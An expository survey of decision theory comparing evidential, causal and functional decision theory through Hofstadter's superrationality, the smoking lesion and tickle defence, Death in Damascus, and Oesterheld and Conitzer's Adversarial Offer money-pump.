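Lewis's argument does not establish which choice is right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that reason requires cooperation even when the players meet only once. The single meeting matters because in repeated play, cooperating now can cause the other player to cooperate later. For this reason, Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, recommends one-boxing if Newcomb's problem repeats indefinitely and two-boxing if it happens once.

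Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, starts from the idea that a valid argument should convince every rational person, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. If reasoning settles what to do in a symmetric game, it must give every rational player the same answer, so either all cooperate or all defect. Since each prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, Hofstadter concludes that each should cooperate, even if the others' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. He calls players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

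Superrational players do not always make the same move. Hofstadter imagines offering a billion dollars to twenty people, one of whom can win it by being the only one to send a telegram. If they all made the same move, nobody would win. Superrational players would each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number came up, giving each player just under a 2% chance of winning. Randomizing this way does not help in the prisoner's dilemma.

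Fourny (2017) calls the superrational solutions of symmetric games "Hofstadter equilibria". He proves that they satisfy two rationality conditions that Halpern and Pass proposed for players who assume their strategies depend counterfactually on one another. A causal theorist can accept the proof but deny that players in separate rooms should make that assumption.

A game theorist can accept that rational players will choose alike without concluding that they will cooperate. Defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other chooses, so rational players both defect, and for the same reason. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player could gain by changing her choice alone.

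Hofstadter's arithmetic example supports this answer. Suppose both children would win a prize if 507 divided by 13 were 49. They would still have no reason to conclude that it is 49. Hofstadter could reasonably reply that the benefits of an answer are irrelevant in arithmetic but not when the question is what to do. But this reply assumes that a player should evaluate an answer by what would follow if everyone reached it. FDT's defenders believe something close to this and causal theorists deny it, so the premise that rational players think alike cannot settle their disagreement.

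Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends in 1983. Each sent him one choice, which he used against all nineteen others. In each pairing, a player got $5 for defecting alone, $3 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone. Each player would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and six cooperated and got $15 each. Sidney Nagel, who defected, said that he had wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Among the cooperators, one had flipped a coin and another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector. Hofstadter thought that nearly all of them had missed the crucial step. Still, he had chosen people he considered about equally bright, and they did not all choose the same way. Anyone who wants to rely on superrationality therefore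 needs more than the other players' intelligence as evidence that they are superrational too.

### Exact copies, near copies and strangers

With an exact copy, the evidence for a high r comes from knowing how the copy came to exist. Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which his double throws a stone whenever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone at the corresponding bird in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it gets things done as well as causing does. Leslie thinks Lewis failed to accept the force of his own comparison.

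A causal theorist can answer, as she does about a perfect predictor, that the copy would still have done what it did if she had chosen differently. This answer is consistent, but she has to give weight to an outcome that she is certain will not occur. This makes an exact copy the hardest case for CDT. In practice, r may be less than 1. Two people who were identical this morning may have different thoughts by the afternoon, and two runs of the same language model can produce different answers.

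For a near copy, the agent might rely on a record of how often similar pairs have matched. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) applies FDT to two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated by supposing that if one cooperates, the other does so with probability 0.8. This treats the correlation as coming entirely from a shared procedure. One way to justify the figure is to suppose that the other player has a 60% chance of running the same procedure and otherwise tosses a coin. The probability of a match is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With the payoffs in the first table, cooperating gains 1 if the procedure is shared and loses 1 if it is not, so FDT and EDT both recommend it whenever sharing is more likely than not. If the 80% came instead from a shared temperament, which plays the same role as the aptitude behind the aptitude test, only EDT would still recommend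 cooperating.

When the other player is a stranger with similar training, EDT's recommendation can depend on whether a player knows which training she had. Suppose both players took the same version of a course that came in two equally common versions. Ninety percent of people who took one version cooperate, compared with 10% of those who took the other, and people who took the same version decide independently. If neither player knows which version they took, each one's choice is evidence about it, and r is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. EDT then recommends cooperating. But if a player finds out which version it was, her choice is no further evidence about the other player's, and EDT recommends defecting. She might find out just by noticing which way she is inclined.

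Deliberation can therefore change r. Scott Buresh, another of Hofstadter's twenty friends, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. Assuming he was typical, he predicted that six or seven people would cooperate, which was very close. He then calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much, and defected. He treated the others as sharing his inclinations but not his later calculation. A record of past matches is likewise a good guide only if the earlier players had thought about the problem as far as the agent has, and knew as much about themselves.

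Thinking further can also make cooperation collapse. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf proposed a game in which twenty people can each press a button for a certain $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is best if everyone else refrains, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. If a player thinks each of the other nineteen is independently 95% likely to refrain, refraining is worth about $377 to her. At 85%, it is worth about $46, and she should press. Hofstadter describes how a slight doubt can take her from the first estimate to the second. She notices herself wavering, infers that the others are probably wavering too, and so wavers more, a process he calls "reverberant doubt". Similarity between the players makes the problem worse, because it makes her own hesitation evidence of theirs.

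An agent facing an exact copy can avoid most of these difficulties because the copy also does any further thinking she does. If the other player is not an exact copy, a value of r measured before she deliberates may no longer apply when she chooses.

### What people do when they know the other's move

Shafir and Tversky, who found that most participants in their Newcomb experiment took one box, also tested people in the prisoner's dilemma. Their 1992 paper, *Thinking through uncertainty*, compares how people played when they knew the other player's move and when they did not. Participants played a series of single games, each against a different opponent. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* describes how, in some games, the experimenters told participants that they had been randomly selected for a bonus group and could learn the opponent's choice before making their own. In one representative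 game, the payoffs were 85 for defecting alone, 75 for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection and 25 for cooperating alone.

| What the participant knew | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| The other had defected | 3% |
| The other had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's choice | 37% |

The result conflicts with the sure-thing principle, under which a player who would defect after learning the other's move, whichever it was, should also defect without knowing it. But the result is roughly what we would expect if some participants followed EDT. A player who knows the other's move is like a chooser who has seen inside the opaque box, so EDT recommends defecting. When she does not know the move, EDT recommends cooperating in the representative game if r is above 60/105, or about 0.57.

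Shafir and Tversky did not think their participants had reasoned so carefully. They proposed that people facing uncertainty often do not work through each possibility, so they fail to notice that they would defect in either case. Others have since suggested different causes. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* describes a theory that people who do not know the opponent's move pay less attention to differences in their own payoffs and more to differences in the opponent's.

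*A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games* (Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the pattern with a model of a selfish player who estimates expected utility from very few imagined outcomes. When the player does not know the opponent's move, the model assumes the opponent has a 50% chance of cooperating whatever the player does, so the two choices are uncorrelated. The model also predicts that people who consider more outcomes will cooperate less. That fits earlier findings that people with higher general intelligence cooperate less and that deliberation increases defection. One might have expected the opposite if most cooperators were evidentialists who had thought the problem through.

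The effect is also less regular than it appears from the original figures. Nobandegani and colleagues cite several independent replications, but *Brainwave Phase Stability* tabulates seven experiments, and cooperation was higher under uncertainty than in both other conditions in only four of them. The largest gap was 14 percentage points.

Changing the payoffs does not distinguish the explanations either. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah found in 1965 that people cooperate more as the ratio r = (R − P) / (T − S) rises. EDT's threshold is 1 / (1 + r), so a higher ratio should persuade more evidentialists to cooperate. But Nobandegani and colleagues' model also predicts this trend. A better test would keep the payoffs fixed, vary how similar the players believe they are, and ask them how likely they think a match is. Experiments with real twins are not a substitute. Twins cooperate more often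 than strangers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody seems to have suggested they do so because of this argument.

There is better evidence that people treat their own tendencies as a guide to other people's. In John Orbell and Robyn Dawes's 1993 experiments on the dilemma, people who intended to cooperate did better when players could decline to play. Orbell and Dawes attributed people's willingness to play to an expectation that others would behave as they would themselves, not to skill at judging opponents. An evidentialist needs a similar belief before she can cooperate for EDT's reason. But someone can also decide to cooperate for a different reason and then expect others to be like her because of that decision.

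## The smoking lesion, where a choice is only a symptom

Causal theorists cite a case where EDT seems to give an answer that almost nobody defends. In Ahmed's 2014 book, a woman called Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her world smoking is harmless. Smokers get lung cancer far more often than other people, but only because a lesion causes both the cancer and a taste for smoking. Susan would enjoy smoking, and nothing she does will affect whether she has the lesion. Neal knows of nobody who denies that she should smoke.

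The case has the same structure as the aptitude test. Its premise comes from the 1950s, when the link between smoking and cancer became widely known and tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both. Philosophers call a case a medical Newcomb problem when a medical condition and a kind of behavior share a cause and neither affects the other. In an example from Nozick's 1969 paper, someone deciding whether to go to graduate school may have a gene that causes both a terrible disease in middle age and a preference for an academic career.

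### Giving up a harmless pleasure

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supplies utilities for the smoker:

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 1 | −9 |
| Does not smoke | 0 | −10 |

Suppose Susan's credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. EDT's totals are:

EU(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

EU(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

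EDT, applied naively, therefore recommends giving up smoking. The totals would be the same if smoking caused the cancer. By this calculation, the tobacco companies' story gives smokers no reason to continue, although the companies assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking.

Under CDT, if Susan's overall credence that she will get cancer is c, smoking is worth 1 − 10c and abstaining is worth −10c, so smoking is better by 1 whatever c is.

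Non-smokers live longer on average, so they could adapt the one-boxers' taunt and ask, in Neal's version, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" A smoker can answer that the lesion is not her fault. Anyone who accepts her answer needs to explain why a two-boxer cannot give a similar answer about an empty box.

What we know about tobacco may distort our intuitions here, but the objection doesn't depend on smoking. *An odd decision theory* (Pruss, 2025) uses ice cream instead. A gene causes a horrible death and also makes people very likely to choose one of two flavors. EDT seems to recommend the other flavor, no matter how much less the agent likes it.

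### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT usually reply that Susan has better evidence about the lesion than her choice. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, she can notice whether she has the craving. This reply is called the "tickle defence", and the tickle is the craving.

Suppose that half of a population of 1,600 people have the lesion, that it always causes cancer, and that nothing else does. The craving affects 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of those without it. Seven in eight people with the craving smoke, compared with one in eight without it. The lesion influences who smokes only through the craving.

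| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 700 | 630 | 100 | 90 |
| No craving | 100 | 10 | 700 | 70 |
| Everyone | 800 | 640 | 800 | 160 |

In the population as a whole, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers will get cancer, which matches Susan's credences above. But among people with the craving, the figure is 90% for smokers (630 of 700) and 90% for non-smokers (90 of 100). Among people without it, the figure is 10% for both. Writing T for what Susan knows about her craving:

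P(cancer | smokes & T) = P(cancer | T)

Once Susan knows whether she has the craving, her choice to smoke or abstain gives her no further evidence about cancer. If she notices the craving, EDT's totals become −8 for smoking and −9 for abstaining. If she notices no craving but would still mildly enjoy a cigarette, they are 0 and −1. EDT recommends smoking in both cases, by the same margin as CDT.

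Ellery Eells developed the defence in the early 1980s and extended it beyond cravings. Huttegger (2023) sets out Eells's reasoning in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. He also assumed that she believes this and knows her own beliefs and desires. That knowledge, which he called a "metatickle", then includes everything she could learn about the common cause from her choice.

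Neal thinks the tickle defence may be too clever. He doubts that it explains why nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke, and suspects that people reason causally and that evidentialists add the tickle afterward. He may be right about the psychology, but EDT only needs to recommend the correct choice, whatever leads people to agree with it.

### When Susan cannot see her motives

The more serious objection is that people do not always know what they want. David Lewis accepted in 1981 that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may not know how strong their desires are before they act.

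Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, because it requires an agent to weigh every relevant causal relationship. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the theories, used by agents who can follow them. Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems* (2021), a blog post about Ahmed's book, questions whether following EDT requires self-knowledge. An agent follows EDT if she chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given her actual beliefs and desires. She could do this reliably without knowing what they are.

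Ahmed's second argument assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose Susan knows that smoking would be bad news and that, if she abstains, she will do so for that reason. By abstaining, she would then learn only that she is the kind of person who avoids bad news, and nothing about whether she has the lesion. So smoking would not be bad news, which contradicts the assumption.

Schwarz offers a case that avoids this argument. A gene causes cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. Susan lacks the gene but doesn't know it, and she cannot tell by introspection how strong her desire is. If she abstains, she can be confident that she is not a carrier. Since she cares much more about avoiding cancer than about smoking, EDT recommends abstaining. She does not know in advance that smoking would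 be bad news for her, because it would be welcome news if she were a carrier.

This version also answers an objection from Yudkowsky and Soares. They call the usual smoking lesion problem "badly confused", partly because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear. In Schwarz's case, the correlation would remain if everyone followed EDT, because carriers would smoke and everyone else would abstain.

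It is hard to believe that someone could be unsure whether she has a desire strong enough to outweigh her own death. Schwarz is not fully convinced that his case is coherent, but if it is, EDT gives the wrong advice and the tickle defence cannot help.

### A lesion that acts on the reasoning

A lesion could also bypass the agent's desires. Bas van Fraassen suggested one that affects whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. Ahmed answers, and Schwarz agrees, that Susan is then choosing whether to try to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the lesion.

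Neal proposes a harder case, in which everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows the facts about cancer, but the lesion influences which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to reason as CDT recommends, so they smoke, while people without it tend to reason as EDT recommends, so they abstain. If interviewed, smokers and non-smokers would report the same beliefs and desires, and there is no craving for them to notice.

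Ahmed had dismissed such a lesion as absurd. A lesion that causes smoking, he argued, would also cause it in people who have never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT do not disagree about what those people should do, so the lesion must affect them in some other way. Neal replies that the story can stipulate that everybody has heard of the correlation. Eells objected that a common cause cannot affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that this would be true only if nobody made mistakes about decision theory, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many people do.

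Neal concludes that EDT mistakenly recommends abstaining in his case. He adds that EDT would also recommend that Susan pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion, although she would smoke whatever the result. With the utilities above, EDT recommends the test only if she thinks the lesion fairly unlikely. Abstaining without a test is worth −2. Testing and then smoking is worth −1 before the fee if her credence that she has the lesion is 0.2 when she decides to take the test. If her credence is 0.5, it is worth −4, and EDT recommends avoiding the test.

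Neal's conclusion also depends on Susan not knowing which rule she follows. If she already knows that she follows EDT, she already has any evidence this gives her about the lesion, and smoking adds none, so EDT recommends smoking. But if all of EDT's followers reason this way, they will smoke too, and the difference between the groups disappears. Neal's case therefore works only for people who have not yet worked out what their own theory recommends. Many people are in that position, but it is less clear that their difficulty counts against EDT.

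### Does self-knowledge also empty the box?

If the tickle defence succeeds, it may also apply to Newcomb's problem, where evidentialists don't want it to. The predictor presumably relies on some feature of the chooser. If that feature affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires, then once she knows what these are, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Eells accepted this result. Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) names him as the most thorough defender of the view that CDT is superfluous because EDT already gives the right answers.

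This leaves an evidentialist who wants to take one box with a dilemma. If agents know themselves well enough for the defence to work, EDT seems to lose its distinctive verdicts about predictors and copies, but otherwise it seems to imply that Susan should give up smoking.

Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would reach the result Eells expected. He supposed that a chooser becomes more inclined toward whichever act currently looks better, and that her choice provides less evidence about the box as she becomes surer of what she will do. She starts out undecided, with one-boxing looking much better, so she moves toward it. As she does, her credence that the million is there if she takes one box gets closer to her credence that it is there if she takes both. When the two differ by 0.001, the extra chance of the million is worth exactly the $1,000 she would give up, and the acts look equally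 good. She stops there, nearly certain that she will take one box.

Huttegger thinks she has no reason to stop reflecting. As long as her choice is still evidence about the box, reflecting further on her own attitudes might tell her more. In his model she keeps reflecting, the gap continues to shrink, and she ends up taking both boxes. He concedes that this need not happen if the predictor knows something she cannot discover about how she decides. But he thinks she would then be in an uncomfortable position, because she would believe that something other than her reasons influences what she does.

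Ahmed answers the dilemma by considering how the common cause works. A lesion plausibly affects smoking through desire, so the defence applies. In a prisoner's dilemma between similar players, the players may share a way of deliberating, which their desires do not reveal. Ahmed accepts some of these dilemmas as realistic Newcomb problems, in which EDT recommends cooperating. Neal finds it odd that Ahmed allows a common cause to affect deliberation here after calling the idea absurd for a lesion. Ahmed has a possible reply, since it is easier to see why two similar people would reason alike about a dilemma than why a cancer-causing lesion would incline people towards one decision theory.

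Suppose a player facing an exact copy of herself knows that she is 95% likely to cooperate, and so thinks the copy is too. If she defects after all, she should conclude that the copy has also defected, because whatever changed her mind changed the copy's. Her choice is therefore evidence about the copy's even when she already knows her inclination. By contrast, when a person with a craving decides at the last moment not to smoke, her change of mind is no evidence about the lesion. EDT can therefore recommend both smoking and cooperating with an exact copy. Eells might object that a rational player finishes deliberating only when she is certain what she will do. But then her credences conditional on doing anything else are undefined, and EDT cannot compare her options.

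This reply preserves less of EDT's case for one-boxing. A predictor who simulates the chooser in detail resembles a copy of her, while one who relies on her temperament resembles the lesion. In the second case, EDT recommends taking both boxes if she knows her temperament as well as the predictor does.

Huw Price takes a more radical approach, starting from the agent's own point of view. Frank Ramsey had written that a person's present choice is, for her, irrelevant to any past event, even if other people can treat it as a sign of the past. On this view, Susan should not treat smoking as evidence about her lesion while she is deciding. Price also argues that if a chooser does regard the contents of the box as evidentially dependent on her choice, she must regard them as causally dependent on it too. EDT and CDT would then agree. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu suggest that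 the two theories appear to disagree about Newcomb problems only because people have misjudged the causal facts. On the objectivist view of causation, an act is a rational means to an end because it causes the end. On the subjectivist view, which Price and Liu favor, an act is a cause of an end because it is rational to use it as a means to that end.

A causalist will reject that reversal. By stipulation, the choice in Newcomb's problem does not affect what is in the box, and she thinks this is a fact about the world that the chooser's credences cannot change. Her view also explains more simply why Susan should smoke, since it needs no assumptions about what Susan knows about herself. Price can avoid the disagreement between the theories only by giving up the ordinary idea that causes come before their effects.

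### Managing the news

Lewis's general charge was that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Abstaining would spare Susan some evidence of cancer without making the cancer less likely. But if the tickle defence succeeds, the smoking lesion doesn't prove the charge.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it either, because FDT also recommends taking one box, but not for the sake of good news. They offer a new case in which kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds a light flashes, red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and green with 90% probability if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure the light in any later round is red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain he will make the same choice each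 time he sees red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

If John does not pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red because he paid in the first, so a red light is weaker evidence of tails. If he gives equal weight to seeing red in either round, his credence in torture falls to about 87%. EDT recommends paying if he cares enough about avoiding torture. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar, because paying has no effect on the coin.

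A tickle would not obviously help John, since he is not inferring anything from a hidden desire. Objections to EDT based on blackmail letters that exploit it share this advantage. But John's case depends on a disputed rule for updating beliefs after possible memory loss. As Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge, on one rival view John cannot lower his credence in torture by paying, and EDT tells him not to pay.

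Defenders of EDT also dispute what makes a theory ostrich-like. Ahmed applies the term only to theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that things are fine. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) makes a narrower causalist complaint, that EDT manages the wrong kind of news, including news about what nature has already provided. That seems the better description, and it applies to John's $1 however "ostrich-like" is defined.

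### How FDT tells a lesion from a predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can smoke and take one box without inconsistency. They imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments. She would accept a commitment to take one box if it were offered before the predictor made its forecast, because it would make her more likely to get the million. She would refuse a commitment not to smoke, even if it were offered before any cancer spread, because it would not make her any healthier.

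FDT makes the same distinction without needing commitments. Unlike an accurate predictor, a lesion does not model Susan's decision procedure, so she should hold her chance of having the lesion fixed when she considers what would happen if the procedure recommended abstaining.

Yudkowsky and Soares work this out for an agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion. They suppose the lesion gives people a taste for smoking worth $1,000, and people without it slightly dislike smoking. The procedure then has two versions, one for each set of preferences. Suppose the agent is in fact running the smoke-lover's version, and p is her credence that she has the lesion. That version controls her act only if she has the lesion, so a recommendation to smoke is worth p × $1,000 more than a recommendation to abstain. Her chance of cancer is the same in both calculations.

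The distinction also holds if the lesion affects how people reason, as in Neal's story. The lesion then helps determine which procedure a person runs, but the procedure's output does not determine whether she has the lesion. If that procedure had recommended not smoking, the people running it would have gotten cancer just as often and had less pleasure.

FDT's recommendation is less clear when a predictor bases his forecast on a gene. Neal discusses a story by John Pollock in which one variant of a gene inclines people to take one box and another inclines them to take two. If the variants affect only people's first intuitions, and the predictor forecasts from a genetic test alone, the forecast depends on the gene and not on the conclusion the chooser reaches. FDT should then recommend taking both boxes. But the predictor may have learned what each variant indicates by watching earlier carriers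 who used the same decision procedure as the chooser. In that case, the procedure's output affected their choices, and so affected the rule he now uses. FDT may then recommend taking one box, although the predictor performs the same test on the chooser in both versions.

Yudkowsky and Soares's account does not settle how much shared reasoning would be enough. They assume a map of what depends on the decision procedure, and describe working out such a map from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. A lesion that merely causes cancer is easy to place on the map, but it is not easy to place a predictor who relies on statistics about people who reason somewhat like the chooser.

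## A seller who predicts the buyer

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem end up poorer than one-boxers, but nobody takes money from them. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case in which a follower of CDT pays a predictor more than he can expect to get back, although he could have kept his money.

In a case called Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes, each priced at $1, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday she predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to take. If she expected him to buy the first box, only the second contains money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both do. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer cares only about money, and he cannot randomize in a way she could not foresee.

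Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so on average he gets back $0.75 for his dollar and loses $0.25. EDT and FDT recommend buying nothing.

CDT uses the credences he has before he treats his own choice as evidence. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller expected him to take the first box and the second box, and let p₀ be his credence that she expected him to take neither. Then:

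P(first box is full) = p₀ + p₂

P(second box is full) = p₀ + p₁

The three credences add up to 1, so these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. So at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to be full, and buying it has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. CDT therefore recommends buying a box, whatever he thinks the seller predicted. Once he has paid, his choice is part of his evidence, and he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

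### Paying to avoid Tuesday

A merely expected loss might not trouble a causal theorist, since CDT and EDT have different rules for calculating expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the buyer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20. He cannot commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday.

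The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday, CDT treats that purchase like any other future event, so he considers what it indicates about the forecast and expects to lose $0.25. CDT therefore recommends paying $0.20 to avoid the larger expected loss. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

This is a Dutch book, a set of offers that an agent finds acceptable and that guarantees him a loss. In a proper Dutch book the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer meet that condition by having a third party make the forecast and fill the boxes, which the seller never opens.

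EDT would also recommend paying on Monday if the buyer knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the trouble comes from CDT's recommendation on Tuesday. A buyer who used CDT to choose a whole policy in advance would refuse Monday's offer, but he would still buy a box if Tuesday's sale were the only decision.

### Death in Damascus

Adversarial Offer resembles an older case that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. Death has an appointment with a man and will wait in whichever city Death expects him to choose. In *New paper*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the man can either stay in Damascus or make a costly journey to Aleppo.

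Suppose that surviving is worth 100, the journey costs 1, and Death's forecasts are right 90% of the time. If q is the man's credence that Death is waiting in Aleppo, CDT's totals are:

EU(stay) = 100q

EU(flee) = 100(1 − q) − 1

If he is nearly sure he will stay, q is about 0.1, and fleeing looks much better, at 89 against 10. If he then becomes nearly sure he will flee, q rises to about 0.9, and staying looks much better, at 90 against 9. Philosophers call this decision instability. Neither act is ratifiable, because CDT stops recommending each one once he is confident he will do it.

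EDT values staying at 10 and fleeing at 9 because of the cost of the journey, so it recommends staying. FDT agrees, because Death and the man are in effect computing the same function. A causal theorist who starts out nearly sure that he will stay would give up almost 80 units for what MIRI calls "a pointless flight from Death", even though people who flee are no more likely to survive.

None of the three options in Adversarial Offer is ratifiable either. If the buyer is sure he will take the first box, he should think the second at least 75% likely to be full, which makes it worth at least $1.25 more than its price. If he is sure he will buy nothing, the same is true of both boxes.

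### Can the buyer protect himself?

The seller needs very little accuracy. If she forecasts which box the buyer will take with 55% accuracy, she can put $2.10 in the other one instead of $3. CDT still values one of the boxes at $0.05 or more above its price, and the buyer still loses about $0.05 on average. A causal theorist could escape the problem by showing that nobody can predict a follower of CDT well enough, but people are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

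The causal theorist might answer that anyone so predictable is not really following CDT. This would imply that no deterministic computer program can follow CDT if the seller can read its code. That is a large concession, because whether an agent follows CDT would then depend on what someone else knows about it.

The buyer could choose between the boxes by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. This would give him at least an even chance of finding the $3 and an average gain of $0.50 or more. CDT does not require him to do so, because randomizing never has a higher causal expected value than the better of the two boxes, and it only equals that value when the boxes tie. A buyer who settles ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and he loses money. An extra cent in one box may be enough to break the tie, and CDT would then reject the coin toss.

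The seller can also discourage coin tosses by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes if she sees him randomize. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose his dollar, so CDT recommends choosing without it, which lets her predict his choice again. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting a coin toss is less realistic than predicting a choice. Randomizing protects the buyer only if he has an unpredictable coin, a reason beyond CDT to use it, and a way to hide that he is using it.

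Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have developed versions of CDT for unstable cases. On their approach, an agent treats her changing inclinations as evidence, recalculates, and chooses only once her credences stop changing. The man in Damascus reaches this equilibrium when q is 0.495, where staying and fleeing look equally good. He therefore does not go to Aleppo just because his first calculation favours it.

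The method helps the buyer less. If he is sure that the seller expected him to buy something, his deliberation settles when he is equally inclined towards each box. He then thinks each box is 50% likely to be full and worth $0.50 more than its price, so he still buys one. His credences do not determine which one, so he has to pick arbitrarily. If the seller can foresee the pick 75% of the time, the buyer loses $0.25 on average, as before. Reaching equilibrium helps him only if the seller cannot predict his pick better than chance.

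Causal theorists also disagree about how an agent's expectations about her own choice should affect it. Weatherson finds four views about the opposite kind of case, where each of two acts looks better once the agent expects to do it. Arntzenius chooses between the acts as EDT would. Gallow adds up each act's payoffs under both predictions and compares the sums. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either act, and Joyce's answer depends on how likely the agent thought each act was when she began deliberating. Weatherson concludes that CDT is now a family of theories.

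Imprecise probabilities offer a better defence. The buyer may have no basis for a single credence about which box the seller expected him to take. He can instead use a set of probability distributions, including one on which the first box is only 25% likely to be full and another on which the second is. He then judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Buying either box is worth −$0.25 and declining is worth nothing, so he declines. On Monday he expects to decline, so he has no reason to pay the $0.20. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because on every distribution that is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

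The buyer is certain that at least one box contains three times its price, yet he refuses to buy either. Someone with precise credences would always buy one. A rule that considers only the worst probability distribution will also reject many ordinary bets that look good on nearly all the others. But buying a box does not causally dominate declining, because either box may be empty, so a causal theorist can refuse both without giving up the dominance argument for two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and they accept imprecise probabilities as one possible way to repair the theory.

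A defender of CDT could say that Adversarial Offer is irrelevant because CDT was never meant for buyers whose choices a seller has predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to objecting that it is unfair to test a car underwater. But Adversarial Offer is very similar to Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to show what is right about CDT. If they exclude Adversarial Offer, it is hard to see why they may keep Newcomb's problem, and they would still need some theory for predictable agents.

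Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) could also accept the loss and deny that an agent's decisions at different times must be consistent. CDT's advice about Newcomb's problem also changes over time, but only because it is given once before the predictor makes his forecast and once after. Here the seller makes her forecast on Sunday, and nothing between Monday and Tuesday changes what the buyer can influence. He evaluates the purchase differently on Tuesday only because it has become his present choice.

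### An evidentialist who pays not to look

Wells describes a case in which EDT's followers are the ones who pay to avoid their own later choice. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The chooser must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. Paying seems absurd, since she gets the same box either way.

After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box and then sets a light as follows:

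| | Expected to take it for free | Expected to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Light on | Second coin toss decides |
| Invoice in the box | Second coin toss decides | Light off |

She may look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor never errs and the buyer sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor expected it, and the light could then be on only if the box contains the check. Paying therefore has an expected value under EDT of $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of the check is only two-thirds, and the expected value is about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying for it leaves a one-third chance of the check and an expected loss of about $3,667. EDT recommends paying in both cases, and it still does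 if the predictor is 99% reliable.

Before she looks, however, her choice gives no evidence about what is in the box, so taking it for free is worth $1,000 and paying for it is worth −$2,000. An evidentialist who foresees what she will do after looking therefore pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

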